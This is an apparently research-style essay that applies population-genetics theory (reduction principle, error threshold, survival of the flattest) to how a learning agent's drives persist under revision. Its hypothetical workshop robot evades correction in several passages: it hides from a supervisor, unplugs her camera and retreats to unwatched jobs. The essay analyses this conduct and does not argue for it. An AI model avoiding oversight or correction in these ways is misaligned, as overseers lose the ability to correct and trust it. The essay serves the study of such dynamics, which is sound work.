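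Mutated genes usually have a low rate of return to their original sequence because they can mutate in so many other ways. *Thermodynamic Basis for the Emergence of Genomes during Prebiotic Evolution* finds that the effect of these back mutations becomes negligible even for moderately long sequences. It is less clear whether lost drives return as rarely. Care could turn into many other aims, so it is unlikely to return by chance, but learning is not a random search. If careful handling still earns the most reward, training may well teach it again.

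Mutations that undo earlier damage can help a protected variant spread. In James and Jain's model, when the damage is mild, a small amount of this recovery raises the chance that a variant with a low mutation rate takes over the population. When the damage is severe, recovery lowers that chance. *Fixation probability of a nonmutator in a large population of asexual mutators* (2017) explains that recovery improves the competing population, but also makes the new variant more likely to appear in a healthy member of it.

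The most serious omission is probably that revision can improve a drive. Bull and colleagues note that models of this kind treat mutation only as harmful and leave out its role in finding better types. Suppose that revision occasionally produces a better care drive with a growth of 1.6, still open to revision at a rate of 0.1. Its replacement rate is 1.44, so it displaces the fully protected version, whose rate is 1.425. A supervisor's corrections are meant to improve the robot, so such revisions may be common. Protection then prevents improvements as well as losses, but the invasion condition includes only the losses.

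### When drives affect one another

The calculations above also assume that a drive's growth and revision rate do not depend on which other drives are present. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, explains that the standard equations can be solved as a linear system only if each type's growth is independent of the types' shares, and that the usual conclusions fail otherwise.

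For example, the supervisor might miss one habit that avoids inspection but would notice dozens. In this case, protection falls steadily from 80 percent when the variant is rare to zero when it has all the control. The cost is still 5 percent and the revision rate still 10 percent. The variant invades as before but loses its advantage once it holds about 41 percent of control. Ordinary care keeps about 35 percent and the background 24 percent. The invasion condition correctly predicts that the variant will spread, but not that it will stop spreading.

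Two favourable variants may also spread at the same time. In organisms that exchange genetic material, both can end up on one chromosome, and *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* analyses the case where this combination takes over. The two-type model has no mechanism for combining a protected care habit with a more highly rewarded one. If the two stay separate, the one with the higher replacement rate displaces the other, so a protected variant that has survived the early risk of chance loss may still disappear partway through its takeover.

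## Why selection favours drives that are revised less often

In the two-type model, a variant of the care drive that resists revision without any disadvantage always spreads, even if its protection is slight. That model treats every revision as a loss. Population geneticists have proved a much more general result, the reduction principle, which allows any number of types and lets some revisions be improvements.

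The principle applies to a population in which selection and mutation are in balance. A modifier is a variant that changes how faithfully other variants are passed on without itself affecting growth. When a modifier enters the population, it spreads if it lowers the rate of change and disappears if it raises that rate. In the workshop robot, a modifier could be a habit of avoiding the supervisor that neither gains nor loses reward.

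### From a repeated result to a theorem

The idea began with recombination, the shuffling of genes between paired chromosomes. *The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments* (Altenberg, 2011) traces it to R. A. Fisher, who asserted in 1930 that selection on certain pairs of genes tends to reduce the shuffling between them. In 1967 Masatoshi Nei built the first model in which one gene controls the recombination between two others. Marcus Feldman analysed such a model rigorously in 1972 and found that evolution reduces recombination. He and his colleagues later found the same for mutation and for migration between habitats. *An evolutionary reduction principle for genetic modifiers* (Feldman and Liberman, 1986) covers all three processes, with any number of variants of the controlling gene.

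Samuel Karlin and James McGregor proposed a rival explanation, that a modifier spreads whenever it moves the population towards a higher average fitness. Both explanations fitted every known case until Karlin and Dorit Carmelli found one in which less recombination would lower average fitness. Feldman and colleagues showed in 1980 that a modifier reducing recombination would spread in that case too. So selection can favour faithful transmission even when that lowers the population's average fitness. This conflict does not arise with revision alone and fixed growth factors, because less revision then always means faster average growth, but it might arise in an agent whose drives exchange parts.

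Karlin had meanwhile proved, while studying how migration between separate habitats affects genetic diversity, that more mixing slows growth. He did not realise that this theorem explains the pattern, and Altenberg made the connection in 1984. Altenberg's early proofs assumed that the modifier is always inherited with the genes it affects. *The Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Linear Variation in Genetic Transmission* (2008) dropped that assumption. *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination* (Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman, 2017) brought the three processes into one framework with any number of gene variants.

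### Why less revision means faster growth

Karlin's theorem concerns a population that grows and then mixes. In the language of drives, one update of such a population is

A(α) = [(1 − α)I + αM]D

D contains the growth factor of each drive, and M contains the probabilities of each new aim when an aim changes. I represents no change, and α is the probability that a revision happens. Karlin proved that the population's long-run growth falls as α rises, provided only that the growth factors are not all equal and that revisions can lead from any aim to any other, perhaps through several steps.

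The reduction principle follows in a few steps:

1. At balance, the resident drives as a whole grow exactly as fast as the average.
2. A new modifier is rare, so it doesn't affect the average. The habits that carry it have the same growth factors as the residents and a different α.
3. Those habits settle into their own mixture of aims, which then grows at a constant rate.
4. If their α is lower than the residents', Karlin's theorem makes that rate higher than the average, and the modifier spreads.

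When habits are equally likely to switch in either direction, the drive with more control loses more than it gains. In the previous section's example, reinforcement multiplies care by 1.5 and speed by 1, and every habit has a 10 percent chance per update of switching to the other aim. Care settles at 76 percent of control. In each update, reinforcement raises its share to about 83 percent, and revision then turns 8.3 percent of control from care into speed and 1.7 percent from speed into care.

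Selection has already concentrated control in the drives that do well, so a typical revision shifts control to a worse one. Lowering α cancels a random sample of revisions, including some improvements, but the losses it prevents outweigh the improvements it gives up. In the example, habits that switch only 2 percent of the time grow by 1.47 per update, about 6.5 percent faster than the residents. Altenberg summarizes the principle as "mixing reduces growth, and differential growth selects for reduced mixing."

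### How much protection can gain

The benefit of less frequent revision is limited. Altenberg (2009), in *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*, shows that a modifier which removes all mutation multiplies its share by at most the highest growth factor divided by the average. In the two-type model these are σ and σ(1 − u), so the limit is 1/(1 − u). The gain per update is therefore at most about 11 percent at a revision rate of 10 percent, and about 1 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

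Selection for protection also grows stronger as the protection covers more parts of a drive. If a care drive has five parts and learning spoils each in 2 percent of updates, guarding one part gives a selective advantage of about 2 percent per update, and guarding all five gives about 11 percent.

This applies only to revisions that affect growth. In Altenberg's model, genes that make no difference to fitness at the balance are not subject to the principle, and he expects them to have higher mutation rates if evolution can tune each rate separately. Something similar should hold for drives. If the robot keeps the outward motions of careful handling but loses their purpose, and its reward does not change, selection does not favour protecting that purpose. A hidden aim would be protected only as a by-product of protecting something that does affect reward.

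### Balance and a steady environment

The proof depends on four conditions, and a learner may fail any of them:

- The population is near its balance.
- The environment, and with it the growth factors, stays the same.
- The modifier controls the whole process of change.
- The protection stays attached to the drives it protects.

Early in training, a learner is not near balance because it is still finding better aims, so a drive that changes easily can spread by finding one. Suppose a variant of care loses 15 percent of its habits to revision at each update, compared with 10 percent for ordinary care. If both grow by a factor of 1.5 before revision, the variant's replacement rate is 1.5 × 0.85 = 1.275, against 1.35 for ordinary care, and it should disappear. But if one of its revisions finds a way of handling parts that grows by a factor of 1.8, the new habits have a replacement rate of 1.53,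 so they take over and the high revision rate spreads with them.

Biologists call such variants mutators. Their success tends to be temporary, because once the better method is common, a version of it with the ordinary revision rate has a replacement rate of 1.62 and displaces them. This is consistent with the *E. coli* lineages in which variants with a lower mutation rate took over. A mutator must also find its improvement before it disappears, which is difficult when it starts rare. The principle should therefore fit a learner best late in training on a settled task, when useful discoveries have become rare.

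The second condition is that the environment stays the same. As Van Cleve explains, the only mutation rate that no variant can then displace is the lowest possible one, typically zero. When environments alternate, selection favours some mutation, as in the workshop that switched every 50 updates. The stable mutation rate falls as recombination separates a trait more often from its mutation rate, and then drops abruptly to zero. Longer stretches between switches lower the stable rates of mutation, recombination and migration. *Evolution in changing environments* (2014) extends such models to environments that change at random, and finds that the three processes respond in similar ways.

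A learner with a fixed reward and a fixed stream of tasks nearly meets this condition, but one that moves between workshops does not, so some openness to revision should persist in it.

The rate of change can also vary while selection stays fixed. Heinrich-Mora and Feldman (2026), in *Recombination Rate Modifiers under Stochastic Transmission*, model a modifier whose recombination rate varies randomly between generations. In one case, the residents recombine at a rate of 0.05 and the modifier at 0.04 on average. The modifier would invade if its rate were constant, but with enough variation it disappears, because the occasional generation with a high rate causes losses that compound.

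The same can happen to a drive. Suppose learning changes 10 percent of ordinary care habits at every update. A protected variant escapes revision for nine updates, and at the tenth a thorough review changes 80 percent of its habits. Its average revision rate is only 8 percent, but after ten updates 20 percent of the protected habits remain, compared with 35 percent of the ordinary ones, before counting growth, which is equal for both. If the supervisor instead reviewed a different tenth of the protected habits at each update, the variant would lose a steady 8 percent per update and would spread. On this model, a supervisor who wants to stop protection from spreading does better to review all the protected habits at once, occasionally, than to divide the same amount of checking across every update. Reviewing them all at once may be hard to arrange.

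### Control over the sources of change

Karlin's theorem requires the modifier to scale all the probabilities of change by the same factor. Altenberg relaxes this by letting the modifier set a separate mutation rate for each gene, under some restrictions, including no recombination. A modifier can then raise some rates and still spread if it lowers others enough. A protected drive may therefore be easier to change in some respects than the drive it displaced.

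Larger departures occur when the modifier controls one process of change but not another. Selection may then favour modifiers that increase the process they control, which Altenberg calls the principle of partial control. The best-studied case is recombination in the presence of mutation. A population that cannot stop harmful mutations may benefit from shuffling its genes more, and one theory of why sex evolved is based on this benefit.

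Drives probably normally have only partial control over how often they are revised. The robot's care habits might change because the supervisor corrects them, because learning a new task interferes with them, or because a batch of jobs was misleading. Staying away from the supervisor affects only the corrections.

Suppose that interference turns 10 percent of a drive's care habits into speed habits at each update, and the drive cannot prevent it. The supervisor can turn speed habits back into care habits, but only in the variant of the drive that works where she can see it. If she restores 10 percent of them per update, that variant grows by a factor of 1.38 per update, while a variant that hides from her grows by a factor of 1.35. The variant that accepts correction gains on the hidden one by about 2 percent per update, because correction repairs damage caused by the interference.

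If the supervisor's corrections mostly damage the care drive, selection again favours drives that are revised less often. Whether selection favours avoiding correction therefore depends on how corrections affect a drive's growth, on average, at the current mix of drives. If a drive has a bad aim but happens to earn reward, almost every good correction reduces its growth.

### Keeping the benefit of protection

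A neutral modifier has no effect of its own on growth. Altenberg and Feldman showed in 1987 that it gains only by becoming associated with the successful genes whose transmission it improves. This association is weaker when the modifier is loosely attached to those genes, but the modifier still gains, at least in a constant environment. The proof by Altenberg and colleagues covers any degree of attachment.

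Protection that covers every habit equally creates no such association. Suppose one care habit leads the robot to unplug the supervisor's camera, and the revision rate of all its habits falls from 10 percent to 2. Every care habit, including the unplugging one, then keeps the same larger fraction of its growth, so the unplugging habit's share among them stays the same. If unplugging also reduces that habit's growth by 5 percent, it shrinks by 5 percent per update relative to the other care habits, which benefit from the missing camera without helping to unplug it. Care as a whole still gains on the background, from 70 percent of control to about 94, for as long as the camera stays unplugged.

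This makes some kinds of protection much more likely to evolve than others. A habit that avoids inspection only when it controls the robot gets all the benefit. General interference with learning, such as blocking all updates, also protects competing habits, so it gives the habit responsible no advantage over them. Selection among drives is therefore a poor explanation for such interference, though an agent that plans ahead might still interfere for the reasons Omohundro gave.

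The protection must also last. In *Implications of the Reduction Principle for Cosmological Natural Selection*, Altenberg (2013) applies the principle to a speculative theory in which black holes give rise to new universes with slightly different physical constants. He proves that the most faithful rule of inheritance comes to dominate, assuming that universes inherit the rule itself without error. Learning may not preserve a protective habit so faithfully. If the ordinary revision rate is 10 percent, a variant that prevents 80 percent of revision and is otherwise identical to ordinary care grows about 9 percent faster. It cannot spread if more than about 8 percent of its habits lose the protection and become ordinary care habits at each update.

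Selection favours both growth and faithful inheritance, which may conflict. Altenberg also concludes from the cosmological model that a physical constant that seems poorly suited to producing universes might instead make inheritance more faithful. Similarly, a drive that persistently forgoes reward could be gaining protection from revision, so an investigator might check such drives for protection first. But forgone reward would be little more than a clue, because learners forgo reward for many ordinary reasons, including insufficient training.

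### When the gain is too small to matter

The principle assumes a population so large that chance plays no part. *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), a textbook chapter, treats chance, mutation and recombination as the three forces that determine what natural selection can accomplish. The biologist Michael Lynch has argued that chance limits how faithful inheritance can become, and he calls this limit the drift barrier. In his account, each further reduction in the mutation rate brings a smaller advantage, until the advantage is too small for selection to outweigh chance.

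Kimura's formula from the previous section shows where the barrier lies for a drive. With an effective sample of 100, a neutral variant takes over with a probability of 1 percent. Consider variants that halve the revision rate at no cost:

| Revision rate before and after | Gain per update | Chance of takeover, effective sample 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent to 5 percent | 5.6 percent | 10.5 percent |
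| 2 percent to 1 percent | 1.0 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 1.1 percent |

In the last row, a variant that halves the revision rate does hardly better than a neutral one. A variant that doubled the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would have a 0.9 percent chance of taking over. If learning produces habits that weaken protection more often than habits that strengthen it, as seems likely, the revision rate will stop falling near this point. With an effective sample of 10,000, a variant that halves the rate from 0.2 to 0.1 percent is twenty times as likely to take over as a neutral one. Learners with little sampling noise should therefore evolve lower revision rates than noisy ones.

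### Avoiding the situations that would correct a drive

A learner that only finds out about the options it chooses will automatically preserve some of its mistakes. If it underestimates an option, it stops choosing it and never discovers the error, whereas if it overestimates one, it keeps choosing it and soon learns better. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described this in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

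Suppose a supervisor watches some of a robot's jobs. She corrects the robot on half of them, and those pay 0.2, while the other half pay 1. Jobs in the storeroom always pay 0.5, so watched jobs are better, with an average of 0.6. The robot begins with watched jobs, keeps a running average of what they pay, and moves to the storeroom for good if the average ever falls below 0.5. It ends up in the storeroom about 70% of the time, including the 50% of cases in which it leaves after the first job. If watched jobs were worse than the storeroom, a lucky start would lead the robot to take more of them, and their pay would correct its estimate.

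The habit of working in the storeroom is now very rarely revised, because the evidence against it exists only in jobs that the robot no longer takes. The habit and its protection from revision are also linked, as the reduction principle requires, because working in the storeroom and avoiding other jobs are the same disposition.

If the whole robot moves to the storeroom, its speed and curiosity habits escape correction along with care, so the move gives none of them an advantage over the others. Care gains an advantage only if the robot chooses the storeroom when care is in control and watched jobs when speed is in control.

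The effect occurs only when the agent learns solely from the options it chooses. It does not occur under multiplicative weights, which receives a payoff for every drive at every update. For other learners, assigning the robot a few monitored jobs regardless of its estimates would remove a drive's protection from revision, although a drive that behaves differently on assigned jobs could still avoid being revised.

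### Starving the alternatives of samples

Under softmax policy gradient, a drive can keep control simply because it already has most of it. With two drives, a rare but better one increases its share of control slowly, as the section on learning rules showed, and with three its share can shrink.

Suppose care pays 1, speed pays 0.8 and curiosity pays nothing, and their shares are 2, 88 and 10 percent. The average payoff is 0.724. Each drive's score changes at a rate equal to its share times its payoff above the average:

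- Care's score rises at 0.02 × 0.276, or about 0.006.
- Speed's score rises at 0.88 × 0.076, or about 0.067.
- Curiosity's score falls at 0.10 × 0.724, or about 0.072.

Speed's score rises twelve times as fast as care's because speed acts 44 times as often, although care has the higher payoff. The softmax sets shares by comparing scores, so care's share shrinks by about 4.6 percent per unit of time, whereas under the replicator equation it would grow by 28 percent. Care's share recovers only after curiosity has nearly disappeared, and by then it is smaller.

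Jincheng Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients eventually finds the best option in problems like this one. The speed they could guarantee depends on the lowest probability the best option reaches along the way, which starvation reduces. They also described how such learners move towards mediocre options and linger there. Gen Li and colleagues later constructed tasks with many successive decisions in which the delay becomes exponentially long. So the protection eventually ends in theory, but training can stop before it does.

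A dominant drive that starves its rivals of reinforcement protects its share of control but does little to protect its aim. Because it acts constantly, it receives most of the updates and is more exposed to revision than the rivals it suppresses. Reinforcement cannot do much to increase a drive that hardly ever acts, but learning also seldom revises it, apart from changes that spill over from training on other things. Such a drive may therefore survive at a tiny share of control, with its aim nearly intact, until circumstances favour it.

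## The error threshold: when revision is too fast for any drive to last

A drive that hardly ever acts may keep its aim for a long time. A drive that acts constantly and earns the most reward can still disappear if learning revises it too often. In the two-type model, care lasts only if its replacement rate, σ(1 − u), is above 1, so the highest revision rate it can survive is

u = 1 − 1/σ

With σ at 1.5, care has 40 percent of control at a revision rate of 20 percent, 10 percent at 30 percent, and none above one third. Biologists call this limit on the revision rate the error threshold.

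### How much content a drive can keep

The chemist Manfred Eigen (1971) derived the threshold in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, where he asked how self-copying molecules could have accumulated information before there were cells. He modeled the molecules as strings of digits, each with a small probability of being copied wrong. A string of 100 digits, copied with 99 percent accuracy per digit, produces a perfect copy only 37 percent of the time, so to last it has to multiply about 2.7 times as fast as its rivals.

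The same reasoning applies to a drive with several parts. Suppose careful handling has L components, such as slowing down near glass, checking the grip, and setting a part down before letting go. Learning revises each component independently with probability ε per update. (This ε is not the step size of Cross's rule.) A drive that has lost any component earns no more than the background.

1. The chance that all L components survive an update is (1 − ε)^L.
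2. The replacement rate is therefore σ(1 − ε)^L, which must be above 1.
3. Taking logarithms, L must be less than ln σ / −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ln σ / ε when ε is small.

With σ at 1.5 and ε at 0.01, a drive can have at most 40 components.

| Components | Chance that an update leaves all intact | Replacement rate | Balance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.36 | 71% |
| 20 | 82% | 1.23 | 45% |
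| 30 | 74% | 1.11 | 22% |
| 40 | 67% | 1.003 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.91 | 0 |

The drive's advantage matters much less than the accuracy of learning, because only its logarithm enters the formula. Halving ε doubles the limit to 80 components. Doubling it through reward alone would require raising σ from 1.5 to 2.25, and a tenfold increase in length would require a σ of about 58. Eigen concluded that copying must become more accurate as a species accumulates information. But he also saw an advantage in copying that is only just accurate enough, because errors supply the variants that can lead to better types. Ochoa and Harvey apply this idea to genetic algorithms in *Recombination and Error Thresholds in Finite Populations* and suggest that the best mutation rate lies just below the threshold.

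### What lies beyond the threshold

Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster later named the mixture of a favoured type and its variants a quasispecies. Close to the threshold, the variants make up nearly all of the mixture, but the drive's content is still recognisable. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* points out that when one type is favoured and all others grow at the same rate, the most common version of each component is the favoured one all the way up to the threshold. An investigator who examined the robot's habits one at a time would almost never find a complete 40-component care drive, but could reconstruct it by taking the most common version of each component.

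Past the threshold, this reconstruction fails too. If each component has two versions, a 50-component drive has about 10¹⁵ variants, and in an infinite population all of them end up with nearly equal shares. A finite population cannot occupy so many variants. Ochoa and Harvey note that it stays clustered even when every variant grows equally fast, but that the cluster drifts. Past the threshold, the notes of a robot that copies them would therefore still resemble one another on any given day, because they descend from the same recent notes, and the robot would not act at random. But what the notes had in common would change from month to month, and reward would not bring the care drive back.

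Short drives can last at revision rates that eliminate long ones. For example, at ε = 0.01, a two-component drive to avoid the supervisor with an advantage of 1.05 would have a replacement rate of 1.03 and persist, while a 50-component care drive with an advantage of 1.5 would die out. Revising everything quickly is therefore a poor way to remove an unwanted drive, because it removes long drives first, including the useful ones.

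### Whether protection can escape the limit

Suppose the 50-component care drive acquires ten more components that protect it from revision, perhaps by keeping the robot away from jobs on which the supervisor often corrects it. If they halve the revision rate of every component, including their own, the replacement rate rises from 0.91 to 1.5 × 0.995⁶⁰, or 1.11, and the drive settles at about 22 percent of control. If they cut the revision rate by only a fifth, the replacement rate is 1.5 × 0.992⁶⁰, or 0.93, and the drive still disappears. They have to cut the revision rate by about a third for the drive to survive.

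Protection raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because learning can also revise the protective components. Halving ε doubles the limit from 40 components to 80, but ten of those provide the protection, which leaves 70 for everything else.

It is harder to explain how the protection first arises. The biological version of this problem is Eigen's paradox. A long genome needs accurate copying, but accurate copying needs molecular machinery that only a long genome can encode. Similarly, a 50-component drive would have to last long enough to acquire protection, but without protection it loses half of its share about every seven updates while it is rare.

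A drive that starts short can avoid the paradox by growing in stages. With 30 components and no protection, the replacement rate is 1.11. Adding one protective component makes the drive longer, so it raises the replacement rate only if it removes more than 1/31 of the revision, or about 3 percent. If each of ten added components removes 5 percent of the original revision rate, every addition raises the replacement rate, which reaches 1.23 with all ten. The drive then has room to grow further.

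But if the protection works only when all ten components are present, each component added before the tenth lowers the replacement rate. A drive with five of the ten has a rate of 1.06, so the original 30-component drive displaces it. Eigen's paradox is therefore most serious when protection is useless until complete.

A learner may also have ways around the paradox that early molecules lacked. Something outside the drive can protect it, for example when a supervisor stops checking a kind of job. Several short drives that reinforce one another might hold more content than one long drive. Some revisions may also leave a drive's behaviour unchanged, and so would not count towards the limit. Partly for this reason, according to an estimate that Bull and colleagues describe, primitive RNA organisms could have kept much longer genomes than biologists had thought.

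### Payoffs that remove the threshold

The limit of 40 components assumes that losing one component removes the drive's whole advantage and that losing more does no further harm. This is an extreme case of diminishing epistasis, in which each additional error does less damage than the one before. Wolff and Krug (2009) show that, in a general class of models, diminishing epistasis is necessary but not sufficient for an error threshold.

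Suppose instead that each component multiplies the drive's growth by 1.05, whichever others are present. Each component then reaches its own balance between reinforcement and revision, at which 79 percent of habits have it, however long the drive is. With 50 components, fewer than one habit in 100,000 has them all, but a typical habit has about 40. A component that adds less than about 1 percent to growth would still vanish at this revision rate, but its loss would not cause the others to vanish.

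Careful handling seems closer to this case, because a robot that checks its grip but doesn't slow down near glass breaks fewer parts than one that does neither. Fast revision would then reduce a drive to its most rewarding components instead of eliminating it.

Wilke cites a proof that a threshold exists only if there are no lethal variants, meaning variants that cannot reproduce, since these don't compete with the favoured type. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* argues against him that a high proportion of lethal variants creates a threshold where the effects of errors multiply.

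In Bull and colleagues' two-type model, every mutation of the inferior type is lethal, yet the favoured type can still disappear, because it loses a larger share of its offspring to mutation than its rival does. I think this difference matters most. Suppose care grows by a factor of 1.5 and its rival by a factor of 1, and revision destroys 40 percent of each. Care's replacement rate is 0.9 and the rival's is 0.6, so care wins. If revision still destroys 40 percent of care but only 5 percent of its rival, the rival's rate is 0.95 and care disappears.

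The threshold is also less sharp when background habits can turn back into care. With σ at 1.5 and a revision rate of 40 percent, care vanishes in the two-type model. But if each background habit has a 1 percent chance per update of becoming a care habit, care keeps about 7 percent of control, and with a 10 percent chance it keeps 29 percent.

### Small samples

Sampling noise makes it easier to lose a favoured type. Ochoa and Harvey restate a result by Martin Nowak and Peter Schuster from 1989, which says that in a population of size N the highest tolerable error rate per component is about

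ln σ / L − 2√(σ − 1) / (L√N)

With σ at 1.5 and ε at 0.01, finite sampling lowers the limit from 40 components to 39 for an effective sample of 10,000, and to 26 for a sample of 100. A 27-component drive is therefore over the limit for a sample of 100, although it would keep about 29 percent of control in an infinite population. Chance can thus matter well before the balance share gets close to zero.

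The exact correction is less certain. *Error threshold in finite populations* (Alves and Fontanari, 1997) found that it shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. The paper's model assumes that each generation randomly recombines the parts of its molecules, an assumption that would suit a learner that mixes components of different drives.

Part of the difficulty is that in a finite population the favoured type always disappears eventually, so one has to decide how soon is too soon. Berger (2020), in *Expansion of error thresholds for the Moran model*, compares three definitions of the threshold:

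- The expected time before the favoured type disappears stops growing exponentially with population size.
- The favoured type lasts about as long as random mutation takes to find it again.
- The long-run distribution of its share no longer has a separate peak above zero.

Berger obtains a correction proportional to 1/√N under all three definitions, but under the one based on rediscovery the correction shrinks more slowly as L grows. That definition is probably the least useful for a drive, because rediscovery by chance takes about as many steps as there are variants, or roughly a trillion for 40 components with two versions each. A learner would either relearn the drive much sooner, because reward guides it, or not at all.

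Far below the threshold, the favoured type is much less likely to be lost by chance. *Critical population and error threshold on the sharp peak landscape* (2012) estimates that if all but one member of a population belong to the favoured type, and there is no further mutation, the exception takes over with a probability of roughly 1/σ^N. With σ at 1.5, this is about 2 percent for an effective sample of 10 and practically zero for 100.

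### Losing a type and losing the population

Passing the error threshold eliminates the favoured type, but other types survive. Bull and colleagues give an example with two types whose growth factors are 3 and 2, in which the better type mutates twice as often. The better type disappears once the other type's mutation rate exceeds 25 percent. The population survives until that rate reaches 50 percent, when the remaining type can no longer replace itself.

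Wilke explains the distinction in terms of soft and hard selection. Under soft selection, the population size is fixed and only relative growth matters, so extinction is impossible by definition. Under hard selection, a population shrinks if its members reproduce too little. Drives inside an agent are under soft selection because their shares of control always sum to one. If a robot loses its care drive, its other drives still control what it does on every job. The nearest counterpart to extinction would be a developer shutting down the whole agent because it performs badly.

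This distinction matters for the theory's best-known application, lethal mutagenesis, in which experimenters have driven some RNA viruses extinct with drugs that raise their mutation rate. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* reviews the approved drugs that do this. Many virologists have taken such extinctions as evidence for Eigen's threshold. *A Glimpse on the Evolution of RNA Viruses*, for example, repeats the view that viruses live so close to the threshold that a small loss of copying accuracy can push them over it into extinction.

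Bull and colleagues, Wilke, and *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* reject this interpretation, arguing that extinction is a demographic process and the loss of the favoured type is an evolutionary one. Other mechanisms can destroy a virus population. *Lethal mutagenesis of an RNA plant virus via lethal defection* attributes the extinction of a plant virus to lethal defection, in which damaged genomes interfere with working ones.

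The virus experiments therefore give little support to the threshold. Bull and colleagues reported in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated one experimentally. There is better evidence for the balance below it. In one study they describe, Christina Burch and Lin Chao isolated an unusually fit strain of a virus that infects bacteria. As it multiplied under the same conditions, its fitness fell back to the level of the culture it came from. This would be expected if the strain was a rare member of a quasispecies that mutation then rebuilt around it.

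### A learner that is pulled towards variety

A learner can spread its control over many options even if nothing revises them. The softmax learner with a fading memory, from the section on learning rules, settles at shares proportional to exp(payoff/T), where the temperature T is the forgetting rate α divided by the sensitivity β. Suppose one of n options has a payoff lead of Δ over the rest, which are all equal. Its share is

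exp(Δ/T) / (exp(Δ/T) + n − 1)

The favoured option has more than half of the control only if Δ/T exceeds ln(n − 1), where Δ is its lead over each rival, T is the temperature and n is the number of options. When Δ is five times T, it keeps a majority against up to 148 rivals. Its share falls to 13 percent among 1,000 options and to about 0.015 percent among a million.

For a fixed number of options, this model has no error threshold, because the favoured option always has the largest share and that share never reaches zero. But if each option is a different combination of L components with two versions each, the number of options n is 2^L. The condition for a majority then becomes L < ln σ / (α ln 2), where ln σ = βΔ is the favoured option's advantage in growth per update. This is Eigen's formula with α ln 2 in place of ε. With σ at 1.5 and α at 0.01, the limit is 58 components, compared with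 40 from Eigen's formula with ε at 0.01.

The change at this limit is also abrupt. The favoured combination has 92 percent of control with 55 components but 1 percent with 65. No real learner, however, could keep a separate score for each of 2⁵⁵ combinations. A learner that scores each component separately, and whose payoffs add up across components, has no such limit, because each component settles at its own share.

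### What sets the numbers in a learner

Under multiplicative weights, ln σ is the step size β times the drive's lead in payoff. The value of 1.5 used above is generous. If β is 0.1 and the lead is 0.3, ln σ is only 0.03. If each component changes in 1 percent of updates, a drive could then have at most two components and still last. For a drive with 40 components to last, ε would have to be below about 0.00075.

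Lowering the learning rate may not let an agent keep longer drives. If the same updates reinforce and revise a drive, halving the step size could halve both ln σ and ε, leaving the limit on drive length unchanged. If the revisions come mainly from noise in the updates, small steps partly cancel one another and ε should fall faster than ln σ, so slow learners could keep longer drives.

The calculation also depends on how many components change together. Suppose each component still has a 1 percent chance of revision per update, but the components of a 50-part drive change in blocks of ten. The chance that the drive survives an update intact is then 0.99⁵, or 95 percent, instead of 61 percent, and its replacement rate rises from 0.91 to 1.43. The drive's survival therefore depends on the number of independent ways in which learning can break it. A single update changes many of a network's weights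 at once, so this number may be much smaller than the number of weights involved.

In a genetic algorithm, the programmer chooses the mutation rate. Ochoa and Harvey give 0.01 or 0.001 per bit as typical values and criticise the common practice of setting the rate without regard to string length. With σ at 1.5, these rates allow strings of about 40 and 400 bits respectively. The same kind of limit applies to the rules in a classifier system, which a genetic algorithm copies and alters.

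Similar models describe learned behaviour that passes from one person to another. *The Basic Reproductive Ratio of a Word* (Nowak, 2000) shows that a language keeps a word only if the word's reproductive ratio, the counterpart of the replacement rate, is above 1, and uses this condition to derive an upper limit on vocabulary size.

No one appears to have published measurements of σ or ε for a drive in a trained network. Experiments on forgetting measure how much accuracy a network loses on an old task, not how often an aim changes. The self-modification experiments described in the first section give a rough bound on u for written values, subject to the limits noted there. If a value survives 100 changes in a row, its revision rate is probably below about 3 percent per change.

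All three quantities would be easiest to measure in an agent's written notes. An investigator could count how many copies each note leaves after a rewrite, how often a copy loses its purpose, and how often any single element of a copy changes. Comparing long notes with short ones would test the prediction that the most detailed notes disappear first.

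## Robust drives and protected drives

A drive can last under fast revision if it is protected or robust. Learning seldom revises a protected drive. It revises a robust drive as often as any other, but many of the revised versions earn nearly as much reward as the original.

Biologists call the success of robust types under fast mutation "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing fitness as a landscape where similar types lie close together. A fast-replicating but fragile type sits on a tall, narrow peak, and a robust type sits on a lower hill with a broad top.

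### When the slower drive wins

Suppose the workshop robot has two kinds of care habit. In precise care, the robot uses an exact grip and speed for each material. This habit grows 1.5 times as fast as the background, but any revision ruins it. Plain care, in which the robot carries everything slowly, grows only 1.3 times as fast as the background. Half of its revisions are harmless, though, because slow carrying works about as well with a slightly different grip.

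At a revision rate of u, precise care has a replacement rate of 1.5(1 − u) and plain care has a rate of 1.3(1 − u/2). The two rates are equal when 1.5 − 1.5u = 1.3 − 0.65u, or u ≈ 0.235.

| Revision rate | Replacement rate of precise care | Replacement rate of plain care |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

Precise care wins at the two lower rates and plain care at the two higher ones. At a rate of 0.4, precise care would disappear even without a rival, while plain care keeps about 13 percent of control. The calculation assumes that a harmless revision leaves a habit as robust as before.

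The error threshold is a special case of this crossover, in which the background is the robust competitor. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* likewise compares crossing the threshold to the selection of a more robust species.

### Digital organisms, viruses and viroids

The best-known test used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) describes how 40 strains each evolved for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one. The experimenters then picked the 12 pairs in which the low-rate strain had the largest lead in copying speed, which was at least 50 percent in every pair and more than tenfold in two. When the partners competed directly, the faster strain won at low mutation rates and lost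 at high ones in all 12 pairs. Choosing the largest leads made this a hard test for the robust strains, although it left out 28 pairs.

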